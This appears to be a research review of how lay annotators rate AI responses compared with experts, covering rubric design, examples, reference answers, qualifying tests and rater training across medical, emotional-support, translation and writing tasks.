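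| What raters judged | Expert with expert (median) | Experts with crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reply expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Whether the reply is relevant | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Whether the reply explores the person's feelings | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| How much practical advice the reply gives | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Whether the reply would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 |
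| Whether the reply dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 |

There was no gap on warmth or relevance. The result for practical advice is surprising, because recognising advice takes no training in psychology. It seems better explained by carelessness, or by different ideas of how much advice deserves a high score, than by a lack of knowledge. For dismissing emotions, Gemini did little better than the crowd, at 0.17, so a model judge can have a good median and still fail on an important question.

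The crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one of the four sets, the experts found the supporter dismissive in some conversations, and in 48% of these at least one crowdworker thought the supporter was validating the person's emotions or showing understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way, but some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers, which gave more chances for one of them to differ. In one conversation, the supporter replied that we all wish things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers gave it four different labels, only one of which was "dismissive".

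Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave credit for good intentions, while experts judged the words. Matthew Groh, a co-author, argues in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) that empathic communication is a skill, and that people who haven't practised it can't truly recognise it in others. These explanations imply different remedies, because clear instructions might stop annotators from crediting intentions but are unlikely to teach them a skill.

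Kumar and colleagues' results give little support to their further claim that training crowdworkers doesn't close the gap. The claim rests on one framework whose annotators had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 annotations. Those annotators fell short of experts on whether a reply explored feelings, but on the framework's other two questions they agreed with the experts' median at least as well as a typical pair of experts agreed with each other. Their average kappa with the experts, 0.53, was also the highest of the four crowd groups. This doesn't prove that the training worked, since each group answered different questions about different conversations.

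In one set of conversations, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings matched the recipients' better than the experts' did, with median kappas of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. The researchers suggest that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's ratings and the recipients'. Even so, lay ratings may be better for judging whether users will feel supported, while experts are the right standard for checking what a reply actually does.

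When a scale is turned into a yes-or-no label, the measured gap between lay and expert ratings can depend heavily on the cut-off. Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on a 7-point question using F1, a common accuracy score that combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that are correct. F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 depending on where they divided the scale. A programme should therefore fix its cut-off before looking at the results.

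### How the gap varies by subject

Studies of other subjects use different questions and statistics, so their results can't be used to rank subjects by the size of the gap. But they show that the gap depends heavily on what annotators judge and how good the responses are.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians rated the accuracy of 150 AI-generated medical answers. Of these, 44% were classed as low accuracy, although an answer could fall into that group if three physicians said "maybe" and none said it was wrong. Lay people found a sample of the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as real doctors' answers. The model is now old, and better models make fewer errors, but lay annotators still have to catch those that remain.

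People can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what is wrong with the other. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice on medicines from physicians and from ChatGPT. Beginner, advanced and expert evaluators each preferred the physician's answer in at least 68 of 70 cases, but their agreement on which answers contained factual errors was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The beginner found errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39. Comparing only their preferences would have missed this gap. The number of answers marked as wrong didn't rise steadily with experience, so individual habits may explain part of the difference.

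A model judge is also a risky substitute for experts when measuring the gap. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that lay users agreed with a model judge 80% of the time on answers about diet and about mental health, more often than specialists in those fields did. Telling the model to act as an expert brought it closer to the specialists and further from the lay users. An annotator who agrees with a model judge may therefore share its mistakes.

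In creative writing, the gap between lay and expert ratings can change greatly with the responses being rated. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 experts with graduate training in writing and 516 lay readers to choose between passages by AI and by trained writers. When the AI worked from instructions alone, the published odds imply that experts judged its writing better about 27% of the time, and lay readers about 57%. After the researchers trained a model on each author's complete works, the figures rose to 58% for experts and 70% for lay readers, which narrowed the gap from about 30 points to 12. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which counted majority votes instead of individual choices, reports a fall from 38.7 points to 6.7. It attributes the change to the loss of clichés and awkward phrases, which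 had put off experts much more than lay readers.

General readers also barely agreed with one another about quality (kappa 0.08, against 0.41 for trained readers). Either carelessness or varied tastes could explain this. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that one group of readers, mostly lay people, prioritized rich language and readability. These readers disagree with experts partly because they value different things, and teaching them more facts, as in the medical case, would not change that.

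### Earlier findings on translations and summaries

Researchers in machine translation ran into these problems before chatbots became common. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a study covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little. The study's researchers attributed this to the crowdworkers lacking the knowledge to notice subtle faults.

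Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had crowd workers and professional translators score ten sets of English-to-German translations from 0 to 6. The crowd's averages ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, which barely separated good translations from poor ones, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranking from WMT, the field's annual competition, was negatively correlated with a ranking based on individual errors marked by professionals. The WMT workers had compared each translation with a human translation instead of the Chinese original, so part of the difference may come from the task. WMT has since given priority to professional translators, according to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

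For summaries, *SummEval* (2020) found that crowdworkers agreed with one another more (0.49) than three experts did in their first round (0.41), but the crowd's average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The crowdworkers gave similar scores for all four qualities they rated, so they may have scored each quality from a general impression of the summary. The experts' agreement rose to 0.71 in a second round, when they could see each other's scores.

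*LongEval* (2023) tested annotators on summaries in which researchers had planted errors. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, got 62% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71. Planting errors lets a programme check answers without asking an expert, though planted errors may be easier to find than a model's natural mistakes.

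### From the pattern of errors to a remedy

A programme should check whether the items are hard before attributing the gap to annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by whether several language models gave them the same label. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement among attentive non-experts fell similarly. Running a few models over the test items is therefore an easy way to find those likely to divide experts, and the programme can then report the gap separately for easy and hard items.

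The remaining disagreements need sorting by kind of fault, by annotator and by direction (too generous or too harsh). Repeated items can test lay annotators' consistency as well as experts'. The table gives the most likely cause of each pattern. Where several causes fit, the annotators' explanations of their scores can help decide between them.

| Pattern of error | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
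| Annotators miss the same technical faults but catch obvious ones | Missing knowledge | Supply the facts, or send those items to an expert |
| Annotators see the fault but score it more mildly, by a steady amount | Different standard of severity | Show expert scores with reasons, then practise |
| High sensitivity, low specificity | Too broad an idea of the fault | Tighten the definition and add examples that just fail to qualify |
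| Low sensitivity, high specificity, across all kinds of fault | Too narrow an idea of the fault, or skimming | Add borderline examples and check the time spent |
| Nearly all scores fall on one or two points of the scale | No clear idea of what separates the scores, or low effort | Give an example for each score and ask annotators to mark each fault |
| Scores for separate qualities rise and fall together | A general impression decides every score | Ask about one quality at a time |
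| Scattered errors, and different answers to repeated items | Carelessness, or vague criteria | Clarify the criteria, allow more time, collect second ratings |
| One annotator differs from all the others | Individual misunderstanding or carelessness | Review that person's work with them |
| Lay annotators and experts both disagree among themselves on the same items | Ambiguous or contested items | Repair the items, or report them separately |

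## Writing rubrics and examples that lay annotators can apply

A labelling programme can narrow the gap between lay and expert grades before it trains any annotators, by asking questions that lay people can answer and putting the facts they need beside each item. Researchers have rarely tested this on lay people rating AI responses. Most of the evidence comes from experts, model judges or other labelling tasks, so we can only infer that it applies to lay annotators.

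### Splitting a global score

When annotators give one score for overall quality, each of them decides which qualities count and how much. A rubric sets these in advance, and it works best when each criterion concerns one thing that a reader can point to in the response. *KWBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models spot the underlying problem in a business task, has criteria like this. For a performance improvement plan, which sets targets for a struggling employee, the grader checks specific claims, such as whether the employee pursues every goal alone, rather than deciding whether the plan is good.

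*RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated graders of health answers with a panel of six clinical experts. The grader that gave overall scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.29 with the panel, while the one that used yes-or-no criteria had an ICC of 0.88. Both graders were language models, so human annotators may gain less from yes-or-no criteria.

Yes-or-no criteria can still require expertise. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts marked whether responses to 101 tasks met criteria that experts had written. Their agreement was only 0.59 by kappa, and lay annotators would probably find the same criteria harder to apply.

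Judging outputs is easier when annotators are given the facts along with the criteria. *Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. One clinician listened to each recording and listed every fact in it, including the irrelevant ones. Three other clinicians then judged the notes against this list without hearing the recording. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.74 for whether the note contained a fact, 0.67 for whether a statement in the note was correct, and 0.52 for how important the statement was.

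Agreement on counts of missing facts was 0.97 when Savkov and colleagues' clinicians used the checklists, compared with 0.37 in an earlier study whose evaluators worked from recordings. The checklists may not explain the whole difference, because the studies used different consultations and evaluators, and Savkov and colleagues' clinicians had also practised and discussed their disagreements. Writing a checklist for a ten-minute consultation took about an hour, but a programme can reuse it for every model's notes on that consultation. Savkov and colleagues suggest that less skilled clinicians could do the marking because it needs little interpretation, but they didn't test this with lay people.

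### Whole answers or single sentences

Annotators can apply a criterion to a whole answer or to each sentence. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using 300 answers to patients' questions, a third written by physicians and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated the answers, and in the sentence-level version they rated up to six sentences per answer. The table shows their agreement, measured with a form of kappa.

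| Criterion | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Telling the patient about risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

A rater can often judge a factual claim from one sentence, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together. Risks are hard to judge whether raters look at single sentences or the whole response, because a missing warning leaves no sentence to rate. Combining the sentence ratings in another way lowered the figure from 0.43 to 0.27, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about risks.

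The gain on correctness may also be smaller than it looks. When the physicians rated sentences, they marked nearly everything correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. The study's version of kappa doesn't adjust for how often raters use each label, so it is high when almost every item gets the same one.

Rating six sentences from an answer took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for rating the whole answer. Rating three sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with those from six. Three sentences are enough for comparing models but not for screening individual answers, because if one of the six sentences recommends a dangerous dose, a random three will miss it half the time.

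Raters seemed to penalise short answers when they judged each answer as a whole. The physicians' answers, which were shorter than the models', averaged 0.78 for correctness when rated whole and 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that the raters mistook length for information. If physician raters make this mistake, lay annotators may well make it too, so it makes sense to ask them about factual claims sentence by sentence and about relevance once, at the end.

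### Asking about presence before severity

Raters tend to agree more about whether something is there than about how much it matters. DISCERN, a 16-question form for judging written health information, has a scale from 1 ("definite no") to 5 ("definite yes"). In *An infodemiology study on exploring the quality and reliability of colorectal cancer*, the investigators agreed on what counted as a definite yes or no but varied in how they used the partial scores in the middle of the scale. For *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled 25 responses from a language model. They agreed 84% of the time on whether the model had corrected an answer (a kappa of 0.68), but couldn't reliably tell a partial correction from an unchanged or worsened answer.

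It is therefore safer to ask whether a fault is present and only then how bad it is, as Chi and colleagues did for emotional support. Sometimes the annotator can skip the severity question, so their own standard of severity doesn't affect the score. For example, an annotator records that an answer about a feverish baby doesn't say when to get help, and a paediatrician decides once how many points every such answer loses.

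### Examples that resemble the item

If annotators must use a scale, each point on it needs an example, because annotators given only words such as "poor" and "adequate" have to guess how experts would separate one score from the next. For an answer about a feverish two-month-old, "ring a doctor if it doesn't improve" might illustrate a 1, "see a doctor today" a 3, and "get urgent medical help now, because any fever at this age needs checking" a 5.

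An experiment with surgical images suggests that examples help annotators more than explanations do. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had 864 annotators outline instruments in 14,040 images. Some annotators got a short text, some got a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, and some got the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone did no better than the short one. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34% across five groups of annotators, mostly on the difficult images. For written responses, the closest equivalent of a picture is a sample response with its expert score.

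A fixed set of examples mostly covers common cases, and annotators have to search it for the one they need. Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020), in *DEXA*, had a computer do the searching. Their task was marking medical abstracts, not rating AI responses. Crowdworkers highlighted the phrases that described a trial's participants, its treatments or its outcomes. The method had three steps:

1. The researchers took sentences that experts had already labelled and set aside 1,636 as possible examples and 426 as a test.
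2. A program called BioSent2Vec turned each sentence into a list of numbers, a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors.
3. For each test sentence, the system compared its vector a with the vector b of every possible example, using the formula similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), which gives 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The worker then saw the three closest examples with the experts' highlighting.

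Workers' average kappa with the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.40 in a control group that had only general instructions and a few fixed examples. When the researchers combined three workers' labels by majority vote, the difference between the groups was small for participants (0.78 against 0.70) but large for treatments (0.76 against 0.46) and outcomes (0.69 against 0.35).

However, the researchers reused the control group's labels from an earlier study with a different interface, instead of assigning workers to the two groups at random. The team's follow-up, *Effective Crowd-Annotation of Participants, Interventions, and Outcomes* (2020), found that giving workers single sentences instead of whole abstracts improved agreement even without tailored examples. Some of DEXA's gain may therefore come from giving workers less text at a time.

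The search can also return unhelpful examples. For a sentence saying that most of a group had no admission during the study, the closest example was about when patients were referred during an admission, which shared a word but didn't help with labelling. Workers found at least one example useful about 72% of the time, and agreed with the experts more when they did.

Bad matches could do more harm with AI responses, because two answers on the same topic needn't share a fault. The closest match to a dangerous answer about warfarin might be a sound answer about warfarin, and an annotator who copied its score would pass the dangerous answer. A programme could show annotators the closest good example and the closest bad one, each with the expert's reason. This is untested, but it would at least make scores harder to copy.

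### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer is one that an expert has written or approved, which annotators can compare with the response. It helps most when only one answer is right. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), giving model judges a reference answer for 500 pairs of this kind raised their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 0.65 to 0.92. But a reference made the judge worse at finding errors in summaries of articles, since one article can have many good summaries. The judge scored 0.77 with the article alone and about 0.62 when it also saw a human-written summary, because it began to flag correct sentences as errors.

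*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that references raised the average agreement between pairs of model judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Agreement may have risen only because all the judges relied on the same reference.

Lay annotators could easily make the same mistake as the judge in the summary test, since they may not know that a different treatment is just as good. They can safely use a reference answer for a question about the maximum dose of paracetamol. For an open question about managing back pain, a list of facts like Savkov and colleagues' is safer, because it gives annotators the facts without implying that a good answer must look a certain way.

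### Which criteria to leave to experts

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had 23 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam rate AI answers to health questions from Indian communities. The participants rated each answer's clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy as "yes", "somewhat" or "no". In feedback surveys, they said that accuracy was hard to judge, even though the researchers had asked only for a general impression. They felt more confident judging clarity, relevance and conciseness. The study had no reference answers, so it could not measure how often the ratings were wrong. Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

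DISCERN has a similar limit. Non-experts can use the form without specialist help, according to *Large language models and child mortality*, but it can't be used to judge scientific accuracy, as *Cannabis for pain* points out.

Google reportedly tried a compromise in December 2024 for contractors who rated its Gemini model. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, contractors could previously skip prompts outside their expertise, such as a niche question about cardiology. The new guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. This could work if the form stores the rating for each part separately and somebody acts on the note. If contractors must still give an overall score, that score will appear to cover the cardiology content even though nobody has checked it.

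### Rewriting "is the medical advice safe?"

This criterion requires knowledge that a lay annotator lacks. Four narrower checks could replace part of it. The third adapts a DISCERN question.

| Yes-or-no check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is every dose within the daily limit on the attached sheet? | Twice the limit for paracetamol | A standard dose for a patient whose liver disease calls for less |
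| If the user mentions another medicine, does the answer discuss it? | Ignoring the user's warfarin | Discussing warfarin but wrongly calling the combination safe |
| Does the answer name a risk of each treatment it recommends? | Recommending a drug without any warning | Warning about nausea but not about bleeding |
| Does the answer say which symptoms need medical help, and how soon? | No advice about seeing a doctor | Telling the parents of a feverish two-month-old to wait three days |

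Suppose a user who takes warfarin asks about a sore knee. The model replies that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin at up to 1,200 mg a day, that it may upset the stomach, and that the user should see a doctor the same day if the knee becomes hot and swollen. This answer passes all four checks, but following it could cause a serious bleed.

*KWBench* has a test that would expose the problem, which is to predict the errors a poor response will make and check whether a response with those errors would still meet the essential criteria. If it would, the rubric is too easy. The programme could make the ibuprofen answer fail by attaching a list of dangerous drug combinations and asking whether the answer recommends one of them.

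No list covers every interaction, so the rubric also needs a question to identify answers that should go to an expert: "Does the answer recommend a drug, dose or change of treatment that the attached sheets don't cover?" A lay annotator can answer this without knowing whether the advice is right.

### Revising the instructions

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) revised their annotator instructions over several pilots while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for models that judge answers about images. The main change was to focus annotators on major errors and omissions. A caption that read only "this is a photo of a person" now counted as inadequate, even though it was true. Annotators were also no longer supposed to fault an answer over doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which.

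The share of items on which all three annotators gave the same correctness verdict rose from 0.61 to 0.75. But the annotators were experts offered $250 an hour. No control group kept the old instructions, so practice or easier items might explain some of the rise. Telling annotators to ignore debatable points also raises agreement without making them better at finding errors.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) describes a fixed cycle for revising guidelines. Each cycle starts with the most common type of disagreement with the reference labels and compares those cases with similar ones that the annotator got right. The comparison is then used to write a general rule with an exception, which in a medical rubric might read: "If the answer tells the user to see a doctor, count it as advice to seek help, except when it gives no symptom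 or time limit." The rule must not overturn labels that were already correct, and if the revised guidelines don't improve agreement, the old ones stay. The researchers tested this on language models that labelled biomedical texts, using 10 documents for revision and another 100 for the final measurement.

### Unread guidelines and missing criteria

Each revision tends to make the guidelines longer, and annotators may not read them. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), some crowdworkers submitted empty annotations even though the researchers had clearly stated in the instructions that they would reject them. In *Early Experiences with Crowdsourcing Airway Annotations in Chest CT* (2017), 244 of 900 annotations were unusable because workers had drawn only one of the shapes the task required. The researchers planned to simplify their instructions, though a confusing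 drawing tool might also have caused the errors.

Rädsch and colleagues surveyed 298 professional annotators, who blamed poor instructions for problems at work more than anything else. But longer instructions aren't necessarily better, as the image experiment showed. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises keeping guidelines for crowdworkers short, because they are paid per item, and suggests putting a summary with examples inside each work item. A programme can also give each annotator fewer criteria at a time, as Zlabinger and colleagues did when they split the labelling of participants, treatments and outcomes into three tasks.

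Narrow criteria also leave out faults an expert would notice unprompted. Experts disagree on what to include. When three trained graders wrote their own rubrics for the same questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. A rubric written by one expert therefore reflects that person's choice of criteria.

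Keeping only the criteria on which raters agree can distort the total score. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three undergraduates scored 24 AI essays and six student essays. The AI essays got more points for formal features and organisation. The student essays did at least as well on creativity and natural Korean phrasing, but the raters agreed only weakly on those criteria. Dropping them would have made the scores more consistent but made the AI essays look even better.

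Savkov and colleagues measured what their checklists left out by having the clinicians listen to the recordings afterwards. The clinicians changed 3.9% of their verdicts on whether a statement was correct, mostly from "incorrect" to "correct", because the note contained a true detail missing from the checklist. A programme can run a similar test by having experts review a sample of responses without the rubric and list every serious fault. A recurring fault that the rubric doesn't cover should become a new criterion. If the uncovered faults differ each time, no list of checks will be enough, and an expert should review those responses before anyone relies on their scores.

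## Selecting and training annotators before they start

Even with a good rubric, some annotators will misread the criteria, skim the answers or lack the knowledge needed to apply the rubric. Before paid work begins, a programme can select annotators whose ratings already match the experts', or train annotators to rate more like the experts.

Programmes often select and train annotators together and report one result. OpenAI's summary labellers, for example, agreed with researchers 77% of the time after paid training, but the company had also dropped labellers who performed poorly, so the figure doesn't show how much anyone learned. A programme that wants to grow needs to know whether its good results came from selection or training. If they came from selection, doubling the number of annotators means testing twice as many candidates, whereas if they came from training, the programme can teach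 people it would otherwise have turned away.

### The arithmetic of a qualifying test

Suppose each candidate rates 20 gold items and needs at least 16 right to pass. If a candidate has the same chance p of being right on every item, the chance of getting exactly k items right is:

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 20. Adding up the results for k = 16 to 20 gives the chance of passing. Someone who is right 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of passing, and someone who is right 85% of the time has about an 83% chance.

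| True accuracy | Pass mark 16 of 20 | Pass mark 32 of 40 | 16 of 20, with one retake on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| 70% | 24% | 11% | 42% |
| 80% | 63% | 59% | 86% |
| 85% | 83% | 86% | 97% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% | over 99% |

Doubling the length of the test excludes more than half of the candidates with 70% accuracy who would have passed the shorter version, but allowing a retake lets many of them pass.

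Now suppose 100 people take the 20-item test. Half of them are right 70% of the time and the other half 85%, so their average accuracy is 77.5%. About 12 of the weaker group and 41 of the stronger group will pass, and those who pass will have an average accuracy of about 82%. Selection alone will have raised agreement with the experts by about four points.

Luck makes the rise look bigger. The people who pass will have averaged about 87% on the test, five points above their true accuracy, because some of them were lucky. Their scores will drop once work starts, even if they try just as hard. Those who fail average 67%, but their true accuracy is 73%, because some of them were unlucky. If the programme trains only these people and tests them again, their scores will rise by about six points even if the training is useless.

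To show that annotators learned something from training, a programme has to test the same annotators before and after it, on different items, and compare their results with those of people who took both tests without the training.

The mix of safe and unsafe responses matters as much as the pass mark. If only 4 of the 20 responses are unsafe, an annotator who never flags anything scores 16 and passes every time. About half of the test responses should be unsafe, or the unsafe ones should have a separate pass mark.

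### Qualifying tests in practice

People who pass a test may agree with one another without agreeing with experts. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to find good raters of summaries. All 200 had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, but 62 failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers. After a short tutorial with good and bad examples, candidates judged three summaries on six qualities. Only 26 made no more than one mistake, and 12 of those completed a further hour of rating.

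Eight of the 12 completed a later task, where their agreement with one another was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not been through the selection. But when the researchers compared the selected workers with experts on 50 of the ratings, the correlation was 0.03, with a margin from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell whether they agreed with the experts. The later task was also new, because it asked workers how much of the information in one summary appeared in another, which the qualifying test had not asked about directly.

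Passing the test doesn't guarantee effort either. One worker passed but then submitted scores in less time than people usually need to read the article. Removing this worker's scores raised the group's agreement on that task from 0.40 to 0.45.

A more recent test had a similar pass rate. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues needed people to highlight errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Candidates read a tutorial and then marked the errors in five texts. Of 230 candidates, 50 passed by achieving an F1 score above 0.5 against the researchers' own markings. When the researchers later reviewed 108 highlights from the main task, they judged only 49 (45%) fully correct. Another 17 had the wrong category of error, and 31 were simply wrong.

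We can't say the test failed, because there was no group of untested annotators to compare with, and they might have done much worse. But the pass mark was strange because, unless the five test texts were unusually clear, it required candidates to agree with the researchers more closely than the researchers agreed with one another. The seven researchers had all marked the same 12 texts, including those five, and their average F1 with one another was 0.44. A programme should measure how closely its experts agree on the test items before choosing a pass mark, since otherwise it may reject good annotators and keep some who passed by luck.

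Some projects select annotators for background instead of agreement. For *MENLO* (2025), which covers how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, an outside vendor supplied three annotators per language, all of whom had to pass a fluency certification. This screens out people who aren't fluent, but two fluent speakers can still have very different standards for a 4.

Selection also gets expensive when few people pass. A programme that needs 100 annotators has to test about 770 people at Zhang and colleagues' pass rate of 13%. Zhang and colleagues spent only about $43 for each worker who finished both stages, but candidates earned roughly $2 an hour during the qualifying test. If spotting an error takes medical training, hardly any lay candidates will catch it, however many take the test.

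### Frame-of-reference training

Frame-of-reference training tries to give raters the experts' standard, so that a programme depends less on finding people who already have it. Psychologists proposed it in 1981 for people who rate employees' performance. For annotators who rate AI answers about a feverish two-month-old, it might go like this:

1. The trainer explains what the annotators are rating and why it matters. In this case it is whether the answer tells the parents to get help soon enough, because a fever at that age can mean a serious infection.
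2. The trainer shows a sample answer for each score on the scale and points out what earned it that score.
3. Each annotator scores several new answers alone.
4. The trainer reveals the experts' score for each answer, with the reason. An annotator who gave 4 to "ring a doctor if it doesn't improve" learns that the experts gave it 1, because it lets the parents wait.
5. The annotators score more new answers and see the experts' scores again, until the two sets of scores are close enough.

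The answers in the last step have to be new, or annotators can succeed by remembering the earlier ones.

The older approach was to warn raters about common mistakes. Clark and Rooney (2021), in *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, did this before raters scored videos of explosives search dogs. They told raters to judge each trait separately, avoid letting a good or bad overall impression affect every score (the halo effect), and use the whole scale where possible. This advice is sensible, but raters can't learn from it what level of performance each score represents.

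Warning annotators about generosity can even make their ratings worse. Suppose experts score three answers 5, 5 and 2, and an annotator scores them 5, 5 and 4, which is two-thirds of a point too high on average. After the warning, the annotator takes a point off every score and gives 4, 4 and 3. The average is now only a third of a point too low, but none of the scores are right, where two were before, and the total error has grown from 2 points to 3. To correct the original error, the annotator needed to know what was wrong with the third answer.

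Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on people who rate employees. *Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis, sorted the training into four kinds: warnings about rating errors, lessons on the qualities to be rated, practice in observing behaviour, and frame-of-reference training. It also separated measures of accuracy from measures of halo and leniency. This matters because raters can reduce halo and leniency without becoming more accurate.

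Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated this work with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The gains varied by type of accuracy. One of the largest was in Borman's differential accuracy, which measures whether a rater's scores on each quality put people in the same order as the experts' scores. This measure doesn't detect a constant bias, so a programme that uses a cut-off, such as rejecting any answer below 3, should also check mean bias.

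The evidence may also overstate how well the method works. According to *Rater training*, an experiment that tested the method's parts separately, earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. Compared with a stricter control group, repeated practice at rating did improve accuracy. A programme with little time for training therefore seems better off spending it on practice than on a longer lecture.

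### Training novices to assess medical trials

In a small experiment reported in *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) trained beginners and compared them with experienced raters, which is close to what a labelling programme would want to know. The raters used a tool for judging whether flaws in a medical trial could have distorted its results. For each possible flaw, such as patients knowing which treatment they were getting, the rater marks the risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

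The beginners were four doctoral students in physical therapy who had never used the tool. The researchers randomly assigned two of them to minimal training, a one-hour lecture and some optional reading. The other two had the lecture, detailed written rules for each judgement, and ten practice articles. An experienced rater discussed their assessments with them after the fifth and tenth articles. This training took about eight hours and was structured much like frame-of-reference training. Each pair then assessed 56 trials, settling any differences between themselves, and the researchers compared each pair's verdicts with those of two experienced raters.

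| Agreement (weighted kappa, range across the judgements) | Minimal training | Standardised training |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of students with experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| One student with the other | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |

The students with more training agreed more with the experienced raters on every judgement, but the difference was clear on only two: whether staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get (a gain of 0.30) and whether missing results could have skewed the findings (a gain of 0.52). Da Costa and colleagues attribute both gains to clear rules. Most of the trial reports gave too little information about how patients were allocated, so raters needed a rule for handling missing information.

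The two trained students also show that agreement among annotators can be misleading. The students agreed perfectly with each other (1.00) on whether the people measuring the results knew who had received which treatment, but their agreement with the experienced raters was only 0.41.

With only two students in each group, the result could depend heavily on one careful or careless person. The statistical tests can't rule this out, because they account for the choice of trials but not of students. The experienced raters also used the same written rules as the trained students, and one of them did the teaching. Some or all of the gain may therefore have come from giving students the rules, which takes much less time than eight hours of training.

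Simple labelling pays $12 to $25 an hour, so eight hours of training would cost $96 to $200 per annotator, plus the expert's time. Before paying to train every annotator this way, a programme could test how much the practice adds by comparing a group that gets it with a group that gets only the written rules.

### Trials with little or no effect

Several trials in medical education, where senior doctors rate trainees, found no benefit from training raters. One randomised trial tested a workshop on 31 doctors who supervise trainees at an academic medical centre. The workshop combined frame-of-reference training with warnings about rating errors and practice in observation. Some doctors attended straight away and the others only after the trial, and both groups rated videos at the start and four weeks later. The reliability of a single rater (ICC) rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the workshop group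 and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group that was still waiting. The difference between the groups could easily be chance. The workshop didn't make the ratings more accurate either, though doctors felt more confident afterwards.

Reliability rose only from 0.40 to 0.43 among raters who attended the workshop, and it rose at least as much in the group still waiting to attend. Without the waiting group, the workshop would have looked like a modest success. *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* describes raters learning to use a form for scoring how well junior doctors teach. After training, exact agreement with an expert's rating improved by 36% and the ICC rose from 0.04 to 0.64. These gains are large, but the study compared the raters only with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement might have happened without training.

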